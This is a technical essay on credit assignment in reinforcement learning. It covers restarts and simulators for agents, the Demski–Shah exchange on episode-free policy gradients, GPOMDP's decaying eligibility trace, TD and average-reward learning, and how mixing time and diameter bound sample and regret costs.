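Zhang proves that a transcript may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent can send jobs to server A or server B, and a setting missing from the transcript is on half the time. In the logs, the agent used A whenever the setting was on and B whenever it was off, and every job succeeded. A might always work while B fails when the setting is on, which would make A better by half a success per job. Or B might always work while A fails when the setting is off, which would make B better by the same amount. Both cases would produce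 identical logs, however many were collected. Restoring the full state, including the setting, and trying the other server would show which case is true.

Engineers have therefore built agent environments that can save and restore much more than text. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes an isolated environment that can return to an earlier point within milliseconds or split into several copies. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for software-engineering tasks, saves the files and the agent's transcript after every turn. If all the first attempts at a task fail, GRPO would have nothing to learn from. The language model then reads the failures and the test feedback, chooses earlier points to return to, and writes a different next turn for each.

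Saving the files alone is not always enough to restore an environment. For agents that operate a browser, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the memory of the running programs. Its tests compare what the agent sees before and after a restart, but the paper acknowledges that they cannot prove that the two states are the same, or that later events will be the same when outside services are involved. Restoring a virtual machine also does not undo its effects on other systems, such as an email it has already sent.

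Restarts also take more time and computation when each continuation has to start a fresh machine and run dozens of turns. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, instead learns a value function for each turn. Its developers report that this was eight times as sample-efficient as scoring turns by running fresh continuations. HCAPO and C3, two methods from March 2026, avoid restarts by using a language model to predict how the task would have gone if a turn had been different. Model-free learning was supposed to work without such predictions. The credit given to a turn is only as reliable as the prediction, and Zhang recommends checking these estimates against real restarts.

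### Proofs about restarts

Experiments show that restarts help in particular tasks. Mhammedi and colleagues asked whether restarts make learning possible under weaker assumptions. In their setting, the agent may return only to states it has already visited. It has a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one, and must find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of episodes.

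Their main result concerns environments with low coverability, meaning that some fixed probability distribution over states and actions exists such that no policy visits any state-action pair with much higher probability than the distribution assigns it. A flat with 20 underlying situations and 5 actions has a coverability coefficient of at most 100, even if the robot's camera produces millions of different images. With restarts, the number of episodes needed grows at most in proportion to H⁵C²log N/ε⁴, apart from smaller factors, where H is the length of an episode, C the coverability coefficient, N the number of candidate value functions and ε the acceptable shortfall in reward. The bound covers a case known to be hard, in which much of what the agent observes, such as traffic outside the window, changes regardless of its actions.

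Restarts matter here because of a problem called double sampling. In a correct value function, the value of an action equals the average of its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Suppose a robot carrying a cup ends up, with equal chances, in a state worth 0 or one worth 10, with no immediate reward. Candidate value function A correctly values the action at 5 and the next states at 0 and 10. Candidate B violates the rule by valuing the action at 6 and both next states at 5. If the robot sees only one next state, A's squared error is 25 whichever state it sees, while B's is only 1. B looks better, even though it is wrong, because it gives both outcomes the same value.

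If the robot can repeat the same action from the same state 100 times, it can compare the value of the action with an average over the next states. A's expected squared error then falls to 0.25, while B's remains 1. Without restarts, a robot that sees millions of different images would never return to exactly the same state. Earlier methods avoided this problem by making stronger assumptions about the set of candidates.

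Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no method can achieve the same result without restarts, but they have not proved it. Their general algorithm would take too much computation to run in practice, but they also give an efficient one that requires stronger assumptions.

Restarts are less powerful for methods that search directly among policies without a value function, as REINFORCE does. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that restarts from visited states are not enough to find the best policy in a given set with a reasonable number of samples, even if the set contains the optimal policy. Starting from a good spread of states is not enough either if the set may lack the optimal policy. Both kinds of access together are enough in environments like the flat with 20 underlying situations, provided the starting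 states are spread broadly enough. Their algorithm then builds a "policy emulator", a small table of states and transitions that approximates how well every policy in the set would do. The table doesn't predict observations, but it is more like a model than anything in REINFORCE.

These worst-case results don't contradict VinePPO's success. A pretrained language model already reaches the right answer fairly often, so training has correct answers to reinforce from the start.

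A simulator also doesn't remove every difficulty of continuing tasks. In *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, Jin and Sidford (2021) let the learner sample the next state for any state and action, and measure success by average reward. They prove that, for methods that fix the number of samples in advance, the number needed must grow in proportion to the mixing time in the worst case. This limit applies whether or not the learner uses the samples to build a model.

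### Is training in a simulator cheating?

Some researchers also called Go-Explore's restarts "cheating", the word Demski used. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that whether restarts are cheating depends on the aim. If the aim is to produce the best Go player, or the best controller for a simulated water plant, the simulator is the problem to be solved, and any use of it is fair. If the simulator stands in for a world where the agent will have to learn, restarts and parallel copies give the agent help it won't have there. Demski's objection fits the second case, since he is concerned with agents in the open world.

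A simulator lets researchers tune a learning algorithm before an experiment. They usually try many settings, such as the size of the algorithm's updates, and keep the best. Rainbow, a well-known method for Atari games, has 25 such settings. Each trial starts in a fresh copy of the environment, and the researchers discard the bad results. In a real water plant, the damage from every bad setting would remain. A simulator may therefore have contributed to an algorithm's success even if the algorithm never restarts its environment.

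One reply to Demski is that the trained policy never uses the simulator. Mhammedi and colleagues require this in their main results, where the simulator is available only during training. A robot trained in simulated flats likewise uses only its network to choose actions in a real flat. AlphaGo, by contrast, also used a simulator to search ahead while it played.

This reply shows that the finished agent doesn't need a simulator to act, but Demski's claim was about how it learned. A remark by Mhammedi and colleagues supports that claim. If the model of an environment is already known, finding the best policy is a matter of computation, since there is nothing left to discover about the environment. A million simulated evenings therefore use the information the programmers put into the simulator to produce a policy, but add no new information about real flats. If the simulated floor has too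 much grip, the robot will learn to take corners too fast, and more training in that simulator will reinforce the mistake.

A stronger reply is that a real environment works as well as a simulator if it is repeatable. REINFORCE needs only sampled episodes with comparable starts, and it makes the same updates whether those come from a real flat or from a perfect simulation of one. The method works because the robot can try again under similar conditions, and a simulator is only one way to arrange that.

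However, a method that works in principle may be useless without the simulator's speed, since 10,000 episodes at one per evening would take 27 years. The reply also doesn't cover Go-Explore or VinePPO, which have to return to the middle of an attempt. Nobody can restore a flat to the moment before the cup fell, even though resetting it each evening is easy enough.

Maths problems for language models fit neither side of the argument well. The environment's rule is to append the chosen token to the text. VinePPO has a perfect model of that rule and relies on it for every restart, so Demski's description is literally true. But the rule contains no information about which steps lead to a correct answer. That information comes from the language model's earlier training and from the program that checks the answers. The simulator is also the actual task, so the policy cannot exploit differences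 between them.

### Learned simulators

An agent can also learn its own simulator. Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues developed, learns from experience to predict how its environment responds to actions, then improves its policy on experience that the predictor generates. The policy update may be the same as in REINFORCE, with predicted rewards in place of real ones, but the whole system is model-based.

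An agent can correct a simulator that it learned itself, but not one that programmers supply. If the tidying robot's predictor was trained on data in which no cup broke, the robot may practise throwing cups into the sink through thousands of simulated evenings and find that it saves time. The first real throw corrects the predictor, and further practice then discourages throwing. Such an agent uses computation to practise and needs real experience mainly to keep the predictor accurate.

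Mhammedi and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for restarts can also run inside a learned model. A robot with a good model could therefore try several actions from one imagined state, even though it can never restore a real state. It would use the model to assign credit, as Demski proposes for agents in the open world.

Dreamer's best-known success, learning to play the video game Minecraft, was still some way from learning in the open world. Vandergrift and colleagues observe that it trained with 64 copies of the game running at once. To imitate learning in a single real world, it should have had only one copy. If the aim was only to master Minecraft, the agent could have planned more accurately with the game itself than with its learned model.

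## Can an agent learn without a model from one unbroken stream of experience?

REINFORCE, as Williams defined it, needs the complete return, so it cannot finish an update until the episode ends. After Rohin Shah offered REINFORCE as a method that learns without a model, Demski wrote in the comments under *The Credit Assignment Problem* that the agent never learns if the episode goes on forever. He cited the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the rule is "well defined only for the episodic case".

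Shah then proposed a variant without episodes. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner credits every action it has taken so far, giving less weight to older actions. Shah expected this to work to some extent, but doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about it. He had the same doubt about running actor-critic methods, which train a policy using a learned value function, without episodes. He said he had very little confidence in these views.

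Demski at first regarded the decaying weights as a fixed and rather bad model, in which an action's effect on a reward depends only on how soon the reward follows. He changed his mind because undeserved punishments and rewards cancel out in the long run, and decided that the decay was better understood as how much weight the agent gives distant rewards. On that view, the variant was a plausible counterexample to his thesis, unless it depended on something like ergodicity.

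Baxter and Bartlett had analysed this method 18 years earlier, in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, and proved several results about it. They called it GPOMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an environment in which the agent may see only part of the state. They credit Kimura, Yamamura and Kobayashi with a similar algorithm from 1995.

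### A trace that decays

GPOMDP stores two lists of numbers, each as long as the list θ of policy parameters. One is the eligibility trace z, and the other, Δ, is the running estimate of the policy gradient. After the robot takes action a in situation s and receives reward r, the program makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇log π(a|s)

Δ ← Δ + (rz − Δ)/t

t is the number of steps so far, so Δ is the average of r × z over all of them. The decay β is at least 0 and less than 1. An action enters the trace at full weight, and its weight is multiplied by β at every later step. With β = 0, only the action just before a reward gets credit for it.

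Neither update uses an ending, a reset or the environment's probabilities. The robot can start anywhere, collect experience for any length of time, move θ slightly in the direction of Δ, and begin a new estimate from wherever it is. A second version, the one Shah described, skips the averaging and adds a small multiple of rz to θ at every step.

### Why the estimate approaches the true gradient

Let η be the policy's average reward per step, d(s) the share of time it spends in state s over the long run, and p(s′|s) the probability that it moves from s to s′. Let V(s) be the expected return from s with β as the discount factor. Baxter and Bartlett show that the gradient of the average reward splits exactly into two sums:

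∇η = (1 − β) Σ ∇d(s)V(s) + β Σ d(s)∇p(s′|s)V(s′)

The second sum describes how a change in the policy alters the next step and how much the resulting states are worth. GPOMDP estimates this sum without the factor β in front. The derivation uses the same logarithm as REINFORCE, so the unknown probabilities drop out again. Baxter and Bartlett prove that Δ converges to the right value with probability 1.

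The first sum describes how a change in the policy alters the share of time spent in each state, d(s). GPOMDP omits this sum, which is safe only if the sum is small. It shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, even though V(s) grows without limit. Each state's value is a common amount, η/(1 − β), plus a remainder that differs between states but stays bounded. The shares d(s) always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the common amount cancels. The factor 1 − β then shrinks the remainder's contribution to zero. The estimate therefore approaches the true gradient of average reward as β approaches 1.

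The theorem assumes that rewards and the ∇log π terms are bounded, and that each policy has a single set of long-run shares that doesn't depend on where the robot started. Demski was therefore right to suspect a condition related to ergodicity, but the method needs neither episodes nor a simulator.

The theory also complicates his view of the decay as a preference. A policy's discounted return, averaged over states in proportion to the time it spends in them, equals η/(1 − β), so it ranks policies exactly as average reward does, whatever the discount. By this measure, a β below 1 introduces an error into the gradient without changing the agent's goal. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) add that the direction GPOMDP follows need not be the gradient of any objective.

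The error can reverse the gradient's sign, as it does for the robot that sweeps everything into the corridor. Sweeping gains 2 tonight but loses 5 tomorrow, when the next door is blocked. If each evening counts as one step and the robot sweeps half the time, GPOMDP's estimate averages 0.25 × (2 − 5β). At β = 0 this is +0.5, the same error as REINFORCE with one-evening episodes. The estimate approaches the true gradient, −0.75, as β approaches 1, but it has the wrong sign when β is below 0.4.

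Demski's interpretation fits the robot's choice on any single evening, since someone who cared about tomorrow less than 40% as much as tonight would sweep. But a robot that did so every evening would earn 5 per evening instead of 8. If a hundred steps separate the choice from the loss, even β = 0.99 is too low to prevent sweeping, because the loss is discounted to 37% of its value, or 1.8, which is less than the immediate gain of 2.

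### Choosing the decay

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001) point out in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* that small steps improve the policy as long as the estimate lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. How close β must be to 1 depends on the environment's mixing time, τ. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (written about 2000, posted online by them in 2025), Baxter and Bartlett bound the bias by Cτ(1 − β), where C doesn't depend on β, so the bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is large compared with τ.

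A β very close to 1 also has a drawback, because old and irrelevant actions stay in the trace. Suppose the robot makes a fair yes/no choice at every step, with one logistic parameter governing all the choices, and each yes produces a reward of 1 after the trace has decayed 50 times. When the reward arrives, the choice keeps 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of its credit if β = 0.9, and about 60% if β = 0.99.

The other choices add noise to the trace. Each contributes +0.5 or −0.5, with a variance of 0.25 that is multiplied by β² at each later step. The variance of the whole trace is 0.25/(1 − β²), which rises from 1.3 at β = 0.9 to 12.6 at β = 0.99.

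Whether the extra noise is worth accepting depends on the delay. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the noise in the estimate to a tenth of its average size, with a baseline of 0.5. For comparison, it includes a robot whose choices are rewarded immediately.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the trace | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Credit left after 50 decays | 0.5% | 60% |
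| Steps needed, immediate reward | about 430 | about 4,900 |
| Steps needed, delayed reward | about 20 million | about 24,000 |

For immediate rewards, the higher β multiplies the experience needed by more than ten. For delayed rewards, it reduces the experience needed by a factor of about 800, because at β = 0.9 almost no credit is left to detect. The robot cannot determine in advance whether rewards will be immediate or delayed, and it must use one β for all its actions.

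Published accounts differ on how fast the variance grows as β approaches 1. Baxter and Bartlett give the rate as roughly 1/(1 − β) in a footnote, but as 1/(1 − β)² later in the same paper, where they cite a separate proof. Baxter and colleagues also give the squared rate. In the short paper, the number of steps that Baxter and Bartlett require for an accuracy of ε grows as τ/(ε²(1 − β)²), which also supports the squared rate.

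Both rates can arise in simple cases. The trace in the example has a variance of 0.25/(1 − β²), which grows at the slower rate. But GPOMDP averages r × z over many steps, and successive traces share most of their contents, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would. If the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step regardless of what it does, each choice adds ±0.5/(1 − β) to the sum before it fades, and the variance of the average over T steps is 0.25/((1 − β)²T). Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this variance by 100.

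A baseline of 1 would remove that noise completely, because every reward would become zero. The average reward is a common baseline, but Greensmith and colleagues prove that it is not always the best constant. For example, if the robot that earns 11 in an evening with the playroom door open and 10 with it shut already opens the door 90% of the time, its average reward is 10.9. With that baseline, the door's parameter moves by +0.01 when the door is open and +0.81 when it is shut. With a baseline of 10.1, it moves by +0.09 in both cases, so there is no noise. The rarer action changes the parameter more per unit of reward, so the best baseline gives its reward more weight.

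Baxter and colleagues tested both versions of the method in small simulated tasks. In a problem with three states, the version that averages before each update found a nearly optimal policy within 100 steps, about ten times faster than the version that updates at every step. When they trained a neural network to steer a puck to a target, the step-by-step version was much slower and did not reliably find a good policy. Shah's cautious prediction about the method was fair.

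### Cutting the stream at a recurring state

An older approach avoids the bias. The designer picks a state the agent keeps returning to, such as the robot sitting on its dock with everything in its place, and the program resets the trace to zero on each visit. What happens after a visit depends only on that state, so the stretches between visits are independent and comparable, and actions in one cannot affect rewards in the next. Each stretch also ends on its own, so the stretches can serve as the episodes REINFORCE requires without anyone resetting the environment.

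Because the stretches vary in length, a robot that maximises reward per stretch could gain by staying away from the dock for longer. Marbach and Tsitsiklis's 1998 algorithm, which Baxter and Bartlett discuss, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. A longer stretch then helps only if the robot earns more than its average during the extra time.

Baxter and Bartlett identify two drawbacks of relying on visits to a chosen state. First, the noise depends on the time between visits, which usually grows with the number of states and may also grow as the policy improves, because a state that is common under a poor policy can become rare under a good one. Second, a robot that sees only part of its environment may not be able to tell when it has returned to the chosen state.

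The state has to recur in full, including the location of every object. If the flat contains 20 objects and each has 5 possible places, there are about 95 trillion arrangements. If all are equally common, the robot will see any particular one once every 95 trillion steps on average. But if people move every object about once a day, the effects of the starting arrangement fade within days. GPOMDP relies on this fading and doesn't need to detect an exact repetition. Baxter and Bartlett state that the mixing time is always shorter than the recurrence time, and often much shorter.

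Another compromise is a fixed window, in which the program gives credit only to the last n actions. It must then store a separate gradient for each of those actions. For a policy with a million parameters and a window of 1,000 steps, that means storing a billion numbers, while GPOMDP stores two million.

An agent can also deliberately try to reach a familiar situation. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) study an agent with one continuous chain of experience and no resets or offline simulation. Their algorithms use ordinary actions to approximate a reset. They prove that the agent can obtain nearly the best average reward in any connected environment, even when it cannot see the full state. The time one algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of hidden states, but it grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look to act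 well.

### Replacing the rest of the return with an estimate

GPOMDP gives an action credit only when rewards arrive. A value function lets the learner act on an estimate instead. The discounted return from a state is the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, bootstraps at every step. It replaces everything in the brackets with V(s′), the estimated value of the next state s′, and uses the result to correct the value of the state before:

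δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here δ is the TD error, and α is a small step size. Suppose the robot values holding a dirty cup in the hall at 0.5 and holding it by the dishwasher at 0.9. It carries the cup from the hall to the dishwasher in a single step and receives no reward. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.39, and with α = 0.1, the value of holding the cup in the hall rises to 0.54. The robot can make this update right after the step, without waiting for the cup to go into the dishwasher or for an episode to end.

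Information about a reward moves backwards through states. When the robot first puts a cup away, the value of the state just before the reward rises. The next time it takes that route, the value of the state before that one rises too. If all values start at zero, the robot needs about 50 such passes before a reward 50 steps away changes the value of the first state, although eligibility traces can speed this up.

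This helps with delays that GPOMDP handles poorly. Suppose opening the playroom door leads to a reward 50 steps later. Once the robot has learned to value an open door above a shut one, opening it produces a positive TD error immediately, so the 50 choices in between cannot add noise to that error. But the robot must be able to observe or remember that the door is open. If it can do neither, state values cannot link the choice to the reward. GPOMDP can still detect the effect, because it links actions to rewards without requiring the state in between.

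Q-learning, which Watkins developed in the late 1980s, applies the same idea to actions. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The robot can use these values by choosing the action with the highest value. Because the update always uses the value of the best next action, the robot can learn about the best policy while experimenting with other actions. This is called off-policy learning.

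An actor-critic method learns both a policy, the actor, and a value function, the critic. After each step, the critic makes its TD update and the actor's parameters change by a small multiple of δ∇log π(a|s), where δ is the TD error. This is the REINFORCE update with δ in place of the return. If the critic is accurate, the average δ after an action is how much more return that action yields than the policy averages from the same state. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor can make it more likely one step later.

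An inaccurate critic introduces bias, just as a low β does. A perfectly accurate critic does not always minimise the noise. Greensmith and colleagues give examples in which a critic that differs from the true value function removes all the variance without adding any bias. A method with a critic is still model-free in the usual sense, because s′ comes from an actual transition in the environment.

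### Policy gradients without episodes

Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the result that justifies the actor's update. Their policy gradient theorem holds for two different goals, the return from a designated start state and the average reward over an endless stream. In the second case it states:

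∇η = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)Q(s, a)

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. Changing the policy also changes how often the robot visits each state, but the formula contains no ∇d(s), so the learner doesn't have to estimate that effect. It will visit states in proportion to d(s) through its ordinary behaviour.

The values in this formula are differential values, which measure how much more reward than average the robot can expect after taking an action. GPOMDP uses discounted values instead, which is why its gradient estimate is biased. An actor-critic method that learns differential values needs no β, although errors in its critic can still distort the gradient.

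### Values without a discount

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give a simple way to learn differential values. Differential TD keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, so that the discount factor is no longer necessary:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + κδ

Here κ is a second step size. Suppose a robot alternates between two states, earning 1 when it leaves state A and 0 when it leaves state B. Its average reward is ½. If A is worth +0.25 and B is worth −0.25, the error on leaving A is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the error on leaving B is also zero. The estimates therefore stop changing, even though the robot continues to earn rewards forever.

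A running average of the rewards would also work here, but the TD error matters when the agent learns off-policy. If the robot spends much of its time experimenting, a running average measures the reward it gets while experimenting, rather than the reward it would get by following the policy it is learning about. Wan, Naik and Sutton's update for r̄ corrects for this difference. They also give a version of Q-learning based on the same principle.

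Many practitioners still use discounting in continuing tasks, but the two-state robot shows why this becomes difficult as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values of A and B are 50.25 and 49.75. With γ = 0.999, they are 500.25 and 499.75. Only the difference matters for choosing actions, and it stays at about 0.5 while the common part grows tenfold. A learner that starts from zero has to raise every estimate to about 500, and until then an uneven error of 1% is enough to hide the difference.

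Naik and colleagues' remedy in *Reward Centering* (2024) is to subtract an estimate of the average reward and then discount as usual. With γ = 0.99, the values of A and B become about +0.25 and −0.25, and stay close to that as γ increases. If someone later adds 10 to every reward, the estimate of the average can rise by the same amount, so the values don't all have to be relearned. Naik and colleagues report large improvements for common discounted methods in continuing problems, including Q-learning and actor-critic methods. Wan and colleagues explain that the average can be estimated from recent rewards or from the TD error, as in differential TD.

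This kind of centering suits endless streams because subtracting a constant from every reward changes every policy's reward per step by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In an episodic task that ends at a goal, the subtraction also changes how attractive long episodes are, so it can change which policy is best.

### Guarantees for tables and for neural networks

The strongest convergence results apply to tables, which store a separate number for every state or every state and action. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal discounted values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't require episodes, but the agent has to keep returning to every state. Wan, Naik and Sutton proved convergence for the tabular versions of their average-reward methods,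 including when the agent learns off-policy.

A neural network cannot treat states separately, because changing the value of one state also changes the values of others. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD learning converges in an intermediate case, where a value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, if the agent evaluates the policy it is following. They also constructed a nonlinear value function for which the estimates grow without limit. Baird showed in 1995 that even with weighted sums, the estimates can diverge when the agent learns off-policy. Dividing experience into episodes wouldn't prevent this, since such divergence can occur in episodic tasks too.

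Values that converge may still produce a bad policy. Baxter and Bartlett cite a worst case in which errors of up to ε in the values reduce the policy's discounted return by 2γε/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, yet errors of 0.5 could reduce the return by 99 in an unfavourable environment.

They also describe a less extreme example with three states, A, B and C, in which only C gives a reward. The value function is a weighted sum of two features, chosen so that the value of C is always five-ninths of the average for A and B. If this function is trained on an agent that already behaves optimally, it makes C look unattractive, and an agent that follows the learned values behaves worse than before. GPOMDP can improve a policy that uses the same features because it doesn't represent the values.

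The guarantees for policy gradients extend to neural networks but are weaker than those for tabular Q-learning. GPOMDP's gradient estimate converges for any policy that meets its conditions, and that policy can be a neural network. Following a sufficiently accurate estimate in small enough steps then leads to a locally optimal policy, while tabular Q-learning finds the best policy overall.

Konda and Tsitsiklis proved a similar result for actor-critic methods in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2000), for average reward and without episode boundaries. The policy can be a neural network, but the critic must be a weighted sum of features that match the policy's gradients, and it must learn faster than the policy. This answers Shah's second doubt for one class of methods. When both the policy and the critic are neural networks, as in most current systems, the known proofs cover only special cases,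 such as extremely wide networks whose parameters hardly change during training.

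## What must the environment provide in place of episodes?

A learner can average out the noise in its updates only if it repeatedly samples much the same choice, so something has to bring the robot back to similar situations. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski thinks policy gradients work only if the agent gets "into the same situation over and over again".

### Episodes force situations to recur

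*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* treats a task's episodes as one endless process in which a reset is just another transition. Under any policy, the robot can get from any state it visits to any other within two episodes, because it finishes the current evening and the next one starts like all the rest. Evenings have a finite average length, so the average time to return to a state is finite too. Each policy therefore has exactly one steady state, a fixed set of long-run shares of time spent in each state. A state's share is 1 divided by its average return time. If the robot stands at the dishwasher with a dirty cup once every 200 steps on average, it spends 0.5% of its time in that state.

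The probability that the robot is in a given state may still never converge over time. If every evening lasts exactly 120 steps, the robot is certain to be on its dock at steps 120, 240 and 360. Slightly varying the length, such as by mixing 120-step and 121-step evenings, removes this pattern.

Researchers who study continuing tasks usually have to assume a steady state, whereas an episodic task guarantees one, even under a terrible policy. For example, a robot that rolls down the cellar stairs loses the rest of the evening, but a reset puts it back on its dock for the next one. The reset makes the fall an ordinary bad state instead of a trap the robot can never leave.

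### Three conditions on an unbroken stream

Without resets, the robot can return to earlier situations only through its own actions and ordinary events in the flat. The table lists three conditions that theorists distinguish, from strongest to weakest, and then an environment that meets none of them.

| Condition | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Kitchen ⇄ hall, with a child who sometimes pushes the robot into the other room and sometimes blocks its way | Every policy keeps visiting both rooms |
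| Communicating | Kitchen ⇄ hall, with no child | The robot can always reach the other room, but a policy of staying put never will |
| Weakly communicating | Delivery box → kitchen ⇄ hall | The same, once the robot has left the box for good |
| None of these | Kitchen ⇄ hall → cellar | The robot can't undo a move into the cellar |

Most guarantees for such environments concern regret, the reward that a learner loses over its first T steps compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Such a guarantee requires an environment that is at least weakly communicating. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2023) assume an ergodic environment for their policy-gradient method in *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm for Infinite Horizon Average Reward*, and the convergence proof for GPOMDP relies on roughly the same assumption.

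The communicating example shows why policy gradients need more from the environment. Suppose the robot's policy has come to favour staying put, so the robot leaves a room only once in a million steps. While it is in the kitchen, it learns almost nothing about the hall. If it never leaves, its long-run reward depends on where it started, so there is no single average reward for the gradient to improve. A learner that keeps a table of states can detect that it has rarely visited the hall and go there deliberately.

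### How long the starting state matters

Even in an ergodic environment, the effects of the starting state may fade slowly. Suppose the robot is in a ring of n rooms and at each step moves one room clockwise, moves one room anticlockwise or stays put, with equal probability. Moves in opposite directions cancel, so after t steps it is typically only about 0.8√t rooms from its start. For the robot to spread around the whole ring, this distance must be comparable to n, which takes a number of steps proportional to n².

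A common definition of the mixing time is the number of steps after which, wherever the robot started, every event's probability is within 0.25 of its long-run value. For this walk, that is about 0.07n² steps for n rooms, or 7 steps for 10 rooms, 710 for 100 rooms and 71,000 for 1,000 rooms. Observations much closer together than this largely repeat the same information. To get 100 roughly independent observations of its policy's reward, the robot needs about 700 steps with 10 rooms and 7 million with 1,000 rooms.

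The mixing time depends on the policy as well as the environment. A robot that heads straight for a particular room needs at most 500 steps on the largest ring. But no policy can mix in fewer than half the steps that separate its two most distant states.

In larger environments, an agent may spend a long time in one region before it moves to another. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such problems, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. They also measured how long the average reward took to settle near its long-run value when agents that already played well switched between Atari games after a fixed number of steps. This time grew in proportion to both the number of games and the number of steps on each. Extrapolating to a common research setup, with six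 games and 50 million steps on each, they estimated that settling would take 5 billion steps for an error of 10% and 15 billion for an error of 5%.

Each Atari game already consists of episodes, but frequent resets within a game don't provide enough recurrence if the agent must also do well across several games and rarely switches between them. Similarly, a household robot could start every evening on its dock and still take years to experience enough winters.

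### What slow environments cost

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure an environment by its diameter D, the largest average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other using the fastest policy for that pair. For a robot whose moves always succeed, a ring of 100 rooms has a diameter of 50. Jaksch and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any learner's regret after T steps is at least on the order of √(DSAT), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions in each.

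Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot must lose no more than 0.01 per step on average. With D = 50, S = 100 and A = 3, and ignoring constant factors, the bound implies about DSA/0.01² steps, or 150 million. Doubling the diameter doubles this number. The ring may be easier, since the bound describes the hardest environment of that size. UCRL2, the model-based algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues propose, has a guarantee of DS√(AT), which ensures a loss this small only after about 750 billion steps. Later model-based work closed the gap between the guarantee and the bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

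Jin and Sidford's lower bound shows that slower mixing requires more samples even with a simulator. They also give a method whose sample requirement grows in proportion to the mixing time, while the best earlier method's grew with the square of the mixing time. Their method solves a discounted problem in which 1/(1 − γ) is proportional to the mixing time divided by the acceptable error. With a mixing time of 710 and an error of 0.01, the learner has to look roughly 71,000 steps ahead.

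A real robot also wouldn't know the mixing time. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* that earlier methods with guarantees, both model-free and model-based, require an upper limit on it as an input. Guessing too low biases the estimates, while guessing too high wastes experience. Their alternative simulates a copy of the process from every state and merges copies that meet. Once all the copies have merged, the starting state no longer matters. Getting a single unbiased sample this way can take a number of steps proportional to the mixing time multiplied by the number of states.

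In one of their examples, adapted here to 100 states, the process stays where it is 99% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random state. The mixing time is at most 300 steps, but two copies of the process take at least 5,000 steps on average to meet. The technique also needs a simulator, since a real robot cannot start in every state at once.

UCRL2 can keep its regret low without knowing the diameter, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, but it needs an upper bound on the diameter to guarantee that its policy is within a chosen distance of the best. A robot may therefore learn to tidy well without being able to determine when its policy is close enough to the best.

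### Guarantees for model-free learners

In tabular settings, regret bounds for model-free methods now grow with the number of steps T at the same rate as those for model-based methods. Optimistic Q-learning (Wei et al., 2020) has regret of order T^(2/3) in weakly communicating environments. UCB-AVG (Zhang and Xie, 2023) reduced this to order √T, the best possible rate.

Results for neural-network policies came later. Bai and colleagues gave the first regret bound, of order T^(3/4), for a policy-gradient method with general policies and average reward. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Approaches for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Markov Decision* (Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) then presented two methods that reduce the noise in the gradient estimates by reusing information from earlier updates. One has regret of order T^(3/5), and the other lowers this to √T by also estimating how the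 gradient changes.

The last column of the table shows the average loss per step after a million steps, if one ignores logarithms and all constants.

| Method | Learns a model? | Environment | Regret | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Yes | Communicating | √T | 0.001 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | No | Weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| UCB-AVG | No | Weakly communicating | √T | 0.001 |
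| Policy gradient, Bai and colleagues | No | Ergodic | T^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Policy gradient, Ganesh and colleagues | No | Ergodic | T^(3/5) or √T | 0.004 or 0.001 |

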